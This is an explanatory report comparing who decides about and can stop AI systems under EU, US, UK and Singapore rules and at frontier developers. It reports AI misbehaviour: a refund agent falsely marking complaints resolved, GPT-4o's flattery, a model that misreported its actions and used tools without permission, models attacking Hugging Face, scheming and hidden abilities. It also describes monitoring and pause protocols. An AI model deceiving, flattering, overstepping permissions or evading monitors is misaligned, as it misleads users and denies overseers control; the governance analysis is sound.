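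A data protection officer may hold other jobs, but not ones that create a conflict of interest. In a 2023 case, *X-FAB Dresden*, the EU's Court of Justice held that an officer has such a conflict if another role involves deciding the purposes and methods of processing personal data. In 2020, Belgium's data protection authority fined a company €50,000 because its officer also headed audit, risk management and compliance.

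Many organizations have put AI governance under privacy, which creates a conflict of interest if the privacy chief is also the data protection officer and starts approving AI uses. The officer would then be checking their own decisions about how the organization uses personal data. The organization can avoid the conflict by having the officer advise on AI while somebody else approves it, but then privacy no longer "owns" AI in the sense many respondents probably meant.

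The GDPR protects data protection officers but gives them no veto. An organization must seek its officer's advice when it assesses a risky use of data, but it may reject that advice. European regulators recommend that it record why. In the German agencies that Schmitz and colleagues studied, data protection staff could block projects, but that power came from the agencies' own arrangements.

The subject is also narrow. There is a reasonable argument that a false "resolved" in a named customer's record breaks the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, but few officers would look for such a record.

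The EU is also considering changes to the GDPR, which White & Case says were still under negotiation when the AI amendment took effect.

### US federal agencies

US agencies follow more detailed rules for their own use of AI. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set these rules in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum but kept much of its structure, including chief AI officers. At least 57 agencies had appointed a chief AI officer by July 2024, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

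Every agency must have a chief AI officer, who can be an existing official, such as the chief information officer, if that person has significant expertise in AI. The largest agencies also need an AI governance board, chaired by the deputy secretary or an equivalent official, with the chief AI officer as vice-chair. Its members must include people responsible for cybersecurity, budget, legal advice, privacy and civil rights. The board's task is to "coordinate and govern" the agency's use of AI, but the memorandum does not give it a vote on individual systems.

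The strictest rules cover *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to put minimum practices in place for these uses.

Suppose a housing agency wants an AI agent to decide applications for rental assistance. OMB presumes this use is high-impact. An agency official who disagrees must explain why in writing to the chief AI officer, who can overrule the official at any time. The project team then tests the agent and writes an impact assessment. A reviewer from inside the agency who had no part in developing the system looks for gaps, and the assessment must include the reviewer's comments. A named official signs to accept the risk.

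The independent reviewer therefore cannot refuse, and the official who signs can refuse but need not be independent. OMB wants agencies to place this responsibility at "the lowest appropriate level", preferably with somebody accountable for the program's results. At the housing agency, that might be the manager whose backlog the agent is supposed to clear. This manager knows the program well and will have to deal with its failures, but is also under the most pressure to approve the agent. But the manager has to read the objections before signing, which makes it hard to claim later that nobody raised them.

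The chief AI officer has a similar conflict, having to both promote AI across the agency and make sure that it follows the rules. An official fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy". Yet only the chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice, and may not delegate this power. A waiver requires a written finding that following the rule would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must renew it every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. The requirement to publish probably restrains an enthusiastic officer more than the waiver criteria do.

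Limited pilot programs are exempt from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies them, though agencies should still follow the practices where they can. An agency could therefore use a pilot to learn how an agent behaves before completing the paperwork, but it could also keep a convenient system in pilot status longer than it should.

If a high-impact use does not meet the minimum practices, the agency must safely discontinue it. This is a firmer duty to stop than most companies have. But someone has to notice that the practices are not being met, and the memorandum does not specify who switches the system off.

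OMB's monitoring requirements go further than the AI Act's. Agencies must design monitoring to detect "unforeseen circumstances", changes to the system after launch, and changes in how people use it. The memorandum's list of risks includes misleading outputs and cases where nobody can readily see that an action took place, such as when an AI application "silently declines to take an action". An agent that marked rental applications as processed without processing them would fall squarely within these rules, even if no statute covered it.

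The rules bind agencies but give the public no rights. The minimum practices do not apply to the intelligence agencies, and the memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems. An agency's internal email assistant would also usually fall outside the high-impact category.

### Automated decisions in California

California's privacy regulator has written rules on automated decisions that cover many private companies. The regulations took effect on January 1, 2026, but companies that already use automated technology for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027, to meet the requirements for those decisions. These decisions are about lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and health care. A company must tell people before it uses the technology on them, let them opt out in many cases, and explain on request how it reached a decision.

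The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A company can avoid them by involving a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This definition of a reviewer is sensible and encourages companies to give reviewers some power, but it is hard to check whether a reviewer meets it. The analysts in the previous section's experiment who mostly adopted their AI agent's preferred option would probably have counted as human involvement.

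California also requires a risk assessment before a company uses automated technology for a significant decision. The company must record the people who reviewed and approved the assessment, who must include someone with authority to help decide whether the processing goes ahead. These people can all belong to the team that wants the system. A member of the executive team must later vouch to the regulator for the company's assessments. The company must review each assessment at least every three years and within 45 days of a material change. An agent's behavior can change a great deal in three years without any event that a company would call material.

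A refund is not on the list of significant decisions. The retailer's hiring agent would be covered, and the refund agent would not.

### Banks

Bank supervisors have the most developed idea of internal challenge, because banks were losing money on faulty models long before they used chatbots. The current US guidance is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which three federal agencies issued jointly on April 17 to replace guidance from 2011.

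Its central idea is *effective challenge*, in which objective experts analyze a model critically and get it changed where necessary. They must understand the model, be independent enough to stay objective, and have the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". The retailer's customer service employees fail to meet this last condition.

The guidance also describes *outcomes analysis*, which compares a model's output with what later happened. For a credit model, the bank checks how many borrowers the model rated as safe later defaulted. Matching the refund agent's "resolved" complaints against the payment records is the same kind of check.

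However, the guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must work out suitable controls for such systems from their general risk management. A large US bank may therefore have an independent expert challenge a simple statistical model that sets credit limits, but have no specific model guidance for an agent that moves money. The guidance is also not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

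Supervisors know about this gap in the April guidance. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced a request for information on generative and agentic AI in its notice of that guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026). In July, the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. The OCC (2026) has separately published a framework that would help examiners evaluate banks' use of agents and what it calls "Super Intelligence" in areas that include payments and customer service. The framework's components include accountability, human control, performance monitoring and independent challenge, so it extends the older ideas to the systems that the April guidance leaves out.

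PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relays a Reuters report that examiners have begun asking about AI in routine examinations without waiting for a final rule. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, now have a set of questions, document requests and risk tiers from their umbrella group. An examiner who asks who can switch a system off may have more effect on a bank than a document that nobody can enforce.

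#### A named executive in the UK

The UK's senior managers regime makes the most senior people at banks, insurers and investment firms personally accountable for the areas they run. Each needs the regulators' approval and has a written statement of responsibilities. Senior managers must take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under effective control. The regulators can fine or ban an executive if the firm breaks a rule in that executive's area, but they must show that the executive did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

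In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 over the bank's disastrous move to a new IT system in 2018. Abarca had relied on a supplier's assurance that it was ready without questioning that assurance enough. An executive who accepts an AI developer's description of its model in the same way could be penalised similarly.

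No senior manager role is specifically for AI, so responsibility could fall to the executive in charge of operations, risk or the business line that uses the agent. Most firms that answered a regulators' consultation in 2022 and 2023 thought the existing arrangements were adequate. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority, the other main regulator, to publish guidance by the end of the year on what it expects of senior managers when AI causes harm.

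Under the regime, the executive who runs a business also answers for its risks, and independence is not required. In its 2023 statement on model risk, however, the PRA expects independent validation and a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework. The statement applies to banks that use their own approved models to calculate capital and, unlike the US guidance, does not exclude generative AI.

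#### Singapore's proposed guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. They cover generative AI and agents as well as older models. A firm's board and senior management would oversee AI risk. The firm would list its AI uses, assess the risk each one poses, and apply controls in proportion to that risk, including testing, human oversight and monitoring. Firms heavily exposed to AI would set up a committee with members from several departments.

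The consultation closed on January 31, 2026, and the draft gave firms 12 months to adapt after the final version. On that schedule, no firm would have to meet the guidelines before 2027.

### Voluntary frameworks

Organizations outside these sectors often turn to voluntary frameworks, which have fewer gaps in coverage because anyone can apply them to any system.

NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework recommends that an organization document who is responsible for what and that its executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. Regular assessments should involve outside assessors or internal experts who did not build the system. The organization should also monitor systems after launch and assign responsibility for deactivating any whose results are "inconsistent with intended use", which is close to a definition of an alignment-relevant failure. Simons and Broniatowski's test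 with simulated managers suggests that a manager who has read the framework may still lack the power to follow it.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets out how to run a *management system* for AI, meaning the policies, roles and reviews an organization uses to control its AI. Top management must assign responsibilities and authority. The organization must monitor how well the management system works, have impartial auditors examine it, and correct the problems they find. The standard's list of controls includes a way for people to report concerns about AI systems, which the retailer's customer service employees could use to report the false closures.

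An outside body can certify that an organization meets ISO/IEC 42001, so customers sometimes require certification in contracts. The certificate covers the organization's management system. An auditor can confirm that a retailer has a process for monitoring its AI agents without testing whether its refund agent gives accurate answers.

Singapore's framework for AI agents, the source of most of the eight decisions at the start, is the most specific about agents. It recommends giving agents minimal permissions, requiring human approval for selected actions, testing and monitoring agents after launch, and having a way to take a malfunctioning one offline. It gives little guidance on what happens if the four groups that share responsibility disagree.

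### The regimes compared

The table covers what each regime requires or, for guidance and voluntary frameworks, recommends. Separate laws cover the developers of the most capable models.

| Regime | Named person? | Independent of the team that wants the system? | Power to stop it? | Monitoring after approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 (high-risk uses, from December 2027) | Yes, the overseers | No | Overseers need authority, and the organization must suspend dangerous use | Yes, based on the provider's instructions |
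| GDPR data protection officer | Yes, where the law requires an officer | Yes, with legal protection | No | Yes, for data protection |
| OMB M-25-21 (high-impact uses by US agencies) | Yes, the chief AI officer and whoever accepts the risk | The reviewer is, the person who accepts the risk need not be | The agency must discontinue non-compliant uses | Yes, including for unforeseen circumstances |
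| California's rules on automated decisions | Yes, those who approve the risk assessment | No | Only over single decisions, if a person reviews them | Review every three years and after material changes |
| US model-risk guidance (excludes AI agents) | Clear roles, but no set position | Yes | Challengers need the influence to get changes made | Yes |
| UK senior managers regime | Yes, with personal liability | No, except for model validation at some banks | Implied by the executive's responsibility | Implied by the duty to keep control |
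| Singapore's proposed guidelines for finance | Board and senior management | Depends on the risk | Left largely to the firm | Yes |
| NIST framework (voluntary) | Executives, plus documented roles | Yes, for assessments | Yes | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | Roles that top management assigns | Yes, for audits | No specific rule | Yes |
| Singapore's framework for agents (voluntary) | Four groups | Not specifically | A way to take agents offline | Yes |

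Laws built around a particular kind of harm have the most difficulty covering an alignment-relevant failure that breaks no other rule. The GDPR covers such a failure only if it involves personal data, and California's rules only if it affects a significant decision. The AI Act covers more, because the people overseeing high-risk systems should be able to detect unexpected performance of any kind, but it requires use to be suspended only when health, safety or fundamental rights are in danger.

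Among the binding rules, OMB's memorandum covers such failures most directly, because it requires agencies to look for unforeseen circumstances. The UK regime can also cover them. An executive who let an agent falsely close complaints for months might have failed to control the business, even if no rule mentioned complaint statuses. UK financial firms also have a general duty to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which a false closure would very likely breach. Broad duties like these leave firms unsure exactly what they must do, but they can apply even when no regulator predicted how an agent would misbehave.

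The NIST framework and Singapore's framework for agents both cover the problem well, but a company can ignore either without penalty. The German agencies had solid oversight mostly where the law required it.

Almost none of the binding rules apply to the refund agent, because the retailer is neither a bank nor a federal agency, and refunds are neither high-risk in the EU nor significant decisions in California. If the agent keeps marking complaints about broken lamps as resolved, the retailer is liable to its customers under ordinary consumer and contract law, but no regulator requires it to assign anyone to detect the problem.

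## How do AI developers decide about their own models?

AI developers deploy their models in two ways. They release them to the public, as OpenAI does through ChatGPT, and their own staff use them, often before any customer can. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define the second, *internal deployment*, as making an AI system available only to the organization that developed it.

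A developer faces the same eight decisions as the retailer, but has more control over the result. If the refund agent closes complaints falsely, the retailer can reword the agent's instructions or buy another model. A developer can retrain the model, which changes the agents of every customer using it.

Outsiders see very little of internal deployment. Stix and colleagues point out that an internal model may have different safeguards and permissions from the version customers get, and that staff may use it to automate AI research itself. One of their main worries is *scheming*, in which a system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A scheming model that helped build its successor might pass this behavior on to it before anyone outside the company had used either model.

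Testing doesn't always come before this use. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one developer reported that outside experts finished their safety tests only after broad internal deployment. Another reported that outside tests for scheming, cyberattacks and the model's awareness of its own situation were complete before broad internal deployment, but some other outside tests were unfinished. A test done before release can therefore come after the company's own researchers have relied on the model for weeks.

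### Who recommends and who decides

The leading developers publish policies on handling their models' most dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of severe harm, meaning events that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

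Suppose OpenAI wants to release a model that might be able to automate cyberattacks. The decision goes through four steps.

1. Staff run automated tests and write a report on what the model can do. If it is dangerous enough, they write a second report on the safeguards.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the reports. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or recommend stronger safeguards or a narrower release.
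3. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.
4. The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for information and review the decision. The board may reverse it.

The advisory group has only a consulting role in the release decision, and the chief executive may skip the consultation. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who settles disagreements within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The group has more say earlier in the process, when it approves the scenarios of severe harm that the tests are based on, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability, and decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear.

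Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. This gives the group some informal influence, because a chief executive who overrules it must expect colleagues to find out.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, staff report on a model's abilities and safeguards, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. They first share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. Requiring two people to approve gives some protection against one person's enthusiasm. However, Jared Kaplan, who became the officer in 2024, is also a co-founder and the chief science officer, so neither decider is independent of the people who want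 the model built. Anthropic reorganized the policy around regular public risk reports in February 2026, and details of the procedure may have changed.

Google DeepMind relies on committees. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* requires an appropriate governance body to approve the company's response when a model nears a dangerous level of ability. The February 2025 version gave three examples of such bodies, including DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and a compliance council at Google, but did not specify which one decides. The September 2025 version extended the framework's reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

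| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Who else learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | Board | Employees who ask, and the public for major releases |
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | Staff who write the reports on abilities and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, through its general powers | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
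| Google DeepMind (2025 framework) | Staff who prepare the safety evidence | A governance body, depending on the case | Presumably Google's executives | Government authorities, in some serious cases |

These policies, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic, are much clearer about who has the final say than Mastercard's published process is. But they focus on catastrophes. They would cover a model that flatters its users or misreports its work only if this added to a severe risk. Persuasion does not meet the criteria of OpenAI's framework, so OpenAI handles it separately. Handling most alignment-relevant failures that a customer would notice therefore requires some other process.

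### Did OpenAI dissolve its Preparedness team?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. An update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

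OpenAI and the Financial Times largely agree on where the duties went and disagree mostly about whether the people who now handle them still count as a team. According to OpenAI, separate research leaders handle cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, and all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biological and cyber risk. Dylan Scandinaro, who ran the Preparedness team, stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

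Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the chief executive decides what to do about it. The reorganization mainly affects who gathers and interprets the evidence. The Next Web overstates the change in formal authority when it argues that the judgment that a model has become too dangerous has moved from a named team to people inside the teams shipping the product.

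That can still matter a great deal, since the advisory group depends on the information it receives. Suppose a model performs modestly on cybersecurity tests because it is hiding its ability. The cybersecurity lead might see a weak model, while someone studying deception might see a reason to distrust the result. Under the new arrangement, Jain has to connect the two observations, which a single team would have a better chance of doing.

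The Next Web sets out a reasonable case for the reorganization. A central team can end up filing warnings that nobody acts on, and specialists who sit with the engineers may notice problems earlier. But, as with TELUS's local data stewards, these specialists may find it harder to be independent.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) describes how the company had weighed the evidence.

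Results looked good in OpenAI's automated tests and in an *A/B test*, which compares the reactions of users who get the new version with those of other users. But some of the expert testers who talk with a model before launch to check that it behaves sensibly thought this one felt slightly off. They did not specifically identify flattery, and OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for it.

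OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update because users in the trial had reacted well, and later called that decision wrong.

The good test results were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and concluded afterwards that the update had weakened the main signal that limited flattery. The A/B test also measured whether users liked the answers, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well on it. That left the testers' impressions as the only evidence from a source that the training had not influenced.

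OpenAI announced several changes:

- Someone must explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch, after considering both measurements and impressions.
- Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can block a launch, even if the company can't measure them well and the A/B test looks good.
- Some users can volunteer to try a version early and comment on it.
- Launch checks include tests for flattery.
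- OpenAI tells users about smaller updates too, including known limitations.

The second change is the most important for decision rights, because it makes a tester's worry a possible reason to stop a launch rather than just something the company might consider. Testers don't get a veto, since somebody else has to agree that a model feeling wrong to them is serious enough to block the launch. OpenAI writes that "we" made the original decision, without naming a person or a function, so its account doesn't show whose judgment had been wrong.

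### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI dropped the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was due to appear in ChatGPT and in OpenAI's coding product, Codex, in October. It was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

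Jain told Zeff that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, because it did not always tell users honestly which actions it had taken. Jain said it also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", because it continued with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. These are the false reports and overstepping described at the start, but this time they were found before any customer had the model. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes Jain as wanting development to be safe whether a model is "in the company, or when we ship it to users".

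It is less clear who made the decision. Jain explained it publicly but may not have made it. OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, so on paper the final decision belonged to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone Altman had designated, possibly Jain. It isn't publicly known whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended against release, whether anyone argued for launching, whether the board reviewed the matter, or whether OpenAI's staff kept using the model internally.

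The alignment tests could have counted in two ways. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on September 1 that an earlier Astra model was the first OpenAI had placed in Critical, its framework's highest category for cybersecurity. For models with dangerous abilities, OpenAI can cite low deception as part of its evidence that its safeguards are adequate, so bad results would weaken the case for release. Alternatively, OpenAI may have applied its 2025 rule that bad behavior alone can block a launch. The framework names the person who decides in the first case, but OpenAI's 2025 account did not say who decides in the second.

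| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence against release | Testers' impressions | Worse results on tests of deception and overstepping |
| Evidence for release | Good test results, users liked it | More capable than earlier models |
| Decision | Launch, then withdraw after a few days | No release |
| Who explained it | OpenAI as a company | The head of safety systems |
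| Who decided | "We" | Not publicly established |

OpenAI may have learned from its mistake, but the second decision was also easier to justify. The researchers had test results that showed a decline from the previous model, while the GPT-4o testers had only their impressions. The decision also followed a summer of incidents with AI agents, including one in which OpenAI's own models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. And the delay turned out to be short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The GPT-6.1 case doesn't show whether OpenAI would keep its 2025 promise to block a launch on impressions alone if necessary.

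### Who can slow down work inside the company?

A release decision comes too late for risks that arise during training and testing. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold for longer. The statement was published under the company's name, and The Next Web notes that OpenAI did not disclose who made the decision.

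The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model with Critical cybersecurity abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August OpenAI described its evidence as preliminary and let some Astra training continue under stricter controls. This may well be consistent with the framework, but much depends on judgments about when "may be Critical" becomes "is Critical" and when the safeguards are specific enough. The people who advise on these questions serve at the leadership's discretion.

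OpenAI also introduced a rule for stopping individual activities, which is more precise about timing than anything the companies in earlier sections have published. It covers training and tests in which the more capable models use tools, and it also covers other tool use by Astra. Small automatic detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which look for problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

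OpenAI's published rule is useful because it makes stopping the default. Teams have to justify leaving the activity running, so an engineer who is unsure knows to stop it. At the retailer, the on-call engineer has to justify switching the agent off. OpenAI's rule doesn't specify, however, whether security can pause a training run on its own if research insists that the alert is false.

Developers also need a technical way to stop a model. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on a statement OpenAI made in November, describes a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Training takes place offline, and work halts automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. If the August timetable still applies, people could take up to an hour to give the instruction to stop.

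OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. Before August, it did not monitor every research run in which models used tools, because it concentrated on those it considered riskiest. Only senior people can decide for the whole company how much research speed to give up for oversight. OpenAI's November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, treats research, internal deployment and public release as three stages with their own safeguards, so use by staff now has its own checks.

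#### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's executives made a similar decision in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed *pretraining* its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

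As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes models more capable. This limit on internal deployment covers the use that Stix and colleagues worry about most, and it gives testers two weeks before a new model can help build a stronger one. That may be enough time to find frequent cheating, but perhaps not a failure that appears only in long projects.

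Executives are the right people to make this kind of decision, because only they can accept a delay for the whole company. They can also end the delay when they like, and a competitor's release or a shortage of money could lead them to do so. Calling the 14-day wait an experiment makes it easier to drop. The wait may also slow the company only modestly. In a December 2026 response, forecasters at the AI Futures Project modeled the training delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

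### A separate team and board for internal use

Stix and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that governance of internal deployment "appears absent". They proposed two new bodies, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, to supervise decisions about internal use and enforce a company's safety policies. These bodies would use technical monitoring as well as human review. A usage policy would set who may use an advanced model and for what purposes. The company would test for scheming before internal use and share key results with cleared staff and government agencies.

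Suppose a developer's researchers want a new model to write the code that trains its successor. Under a plausible version of this proposal, the team would check the test results, give the model only the permissions the project needs, and monitor its work. The board would decide whether to allow such a sensitive use. The researchers would no longer be the only people judging whether their tool was safe, and someone would be accountable for any failure from the first day of internal use.

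An objection is that internal deployment has no clear starting point. Researchers constantly test unfinished versions of a model, and a board that had to approve each one would either stop the research or approve everything. Risk tiers could help if, for example, the board had to approve a version only when many employees get it or when it may change important systems. As elsewhere, though, whoever assigns the tiers might not know how the model will behave.

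The board could also become another advisory group, adding little to what OpenAI already has, if the chief executive appoints its members and can decide without them. To avoid this, the board would need a veto, or at least the right to take a disagreement to the company's directors. Its members would also need their own access to test results, since a board that hears only from enthusiastic researchers will have little reason to object.

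Stix and most of the co-authors work at Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming and would probably get more work if developers adopted the proposal. This doesn't make the argument wrong, and the events of 2026 support their concern that serious failures can happen before release. But nobody has shown that a company with these two bodies would catch more of these failures.

### Internal audit and outside assessors

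In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Jonas Schuett instead proposes that developers adopt the third of the three lines, an audit department that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. It would examine whether the company's risk management works, give the board a more accurate picture than executives might, and act as a contact for whistleblowers, but it would not approve models.

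An auditor reviewing OpenAI's launch process before the GPT-4o update, for example, could have asked what happens when expert testers object but the metrics look good. If nobody could answer, the auditor could have reported the gap to the board before the update was released. The auditor would not have needed to understand why the model flattered people.

One objection to internal audit is that auditors tend to check what they can document. Like the retailer's compliance officer, who confirmed that every large refund had an approval, they could confirm that every required test was completed and still miss a failure that no test covers. Few people understand both auditing and frontier models, and an annual audit plan is poorly suited to new models arriving every few weeks. A clean report might also make directors ask fewer questions. Schuett accepts that internal audit might not be sufficient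 but considers it an obvious first step. That seems fair as long as nobody treats an audit as a test of the model.

Outside experts could supply the technical knowledge. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. These groups have a secure workspace at the company, and the pilot's rules cover disputes, conflicts of interest, conversations with employees and publication. The assessors probably understand models far better than ordinary auditors do. But OpenAI chose them and can presumably end the pilot, whereas an internal audit department that reports to the board is a permanent part of the company.

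OpenAI is also considering a stricter requirement for its own researchers. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published on the day the GPT-6.1 decision became public, argues for requiring structured safety documentation before certain frontier training runs continue. A *safety case* is an evidence-based argument that a risk is acceptable, like those engineers write in aviation and nuclear power. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration and is still working on the rules. The rules' effect on decision rights will depend on who has to accept the argument and whether that person can refuse it.

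### What the law requires of developers

Several laws apply specifically to developers of the most capable models. They mostly require a company to assign responsibilities and publish its procedures, but let the company choose who decides.

#### The EU code of practice

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contains the most detailed division. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, but the code is a way to show compliance with binding duties in the AI Act. It separates four tasks:

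- **Oversight.** A board committee or another independent body supervises how the company manages severe risks.
- **Ownership.** The executives who run research or products manage the risks that their work creates.
- **Support and monitoring.** Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps with this and checks it. This person may not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance.** Internal auditors or outside assessors examine whether the arrangement works and report to the board or a similar body.

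A company that follows this division is presumed to have assigned responsibility properly, but it may choose another that suits its structure. The rule about support and monitoring is valuable because it leaves at least one executive who isn't rushing to finish the model. It could matter at OpenAI, which moved safety back into research in July 2026, according to The Next Web. If the head of research also supervises the people who monitor risks, OpenAI would need another executive to fill this role.

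The code commits companies not to go ahead with a model whose risks are unacceptable. It doesn't specify who decides whether the risks are acceptable when research and risk staff disagree.

#### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes their internal governance and how they review risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover the risk that a model used internally gets around its oversight. Developers regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

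The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. One type of incident is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Employees who work on these risks have legal protection if they report serious dangers, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. These protections make it harder for managers to punish a tester who objects to a launch, but they don't give the tester the power to stop it.

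A developer that learns to reach the same abilities with less computing power can fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations with an equally dangerous model. The bar for "catastrophic" is also high, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, so a model with GPT-4o's flattery would probably not trigger a report.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how a company can meet these duties while specifying little about individual people. It makes one subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for complying with the California law and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, for complying with the EU code. For who decides about deployment, it refers readers to the voluntary Preparedness Framework, under which the chief executive can act without the Safety Advisory Group. A law that requires a company to follow its own procedures does not prevent the chief executive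 from doing so if those procedures allow it.

Under the same document, safety leaders, the security chief and several other executives may propose changes, but the legal department oversees the process and determines which updates are required. Two boards see the important updates. Lawyers are better placed to judge what the law demands than whether a test for deception is good enough. The framework covers internal use only when a model might get around its oversight. OpenAI describes most of its risk tiers for loss of control as exploratory.

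New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that the act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The short deadline gives companies a reason to decide in advance which department should judge an incident, because a company that spends two days working that out has only one day left to report it.

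Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits begin in 2028. They will do part of what Schuett wants from internal audit, and a developer can't cancel them. But the auditors will still depend on records that the company keeps, including any notes that a model felt slightly off.

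## What do documented failures show about who decided?

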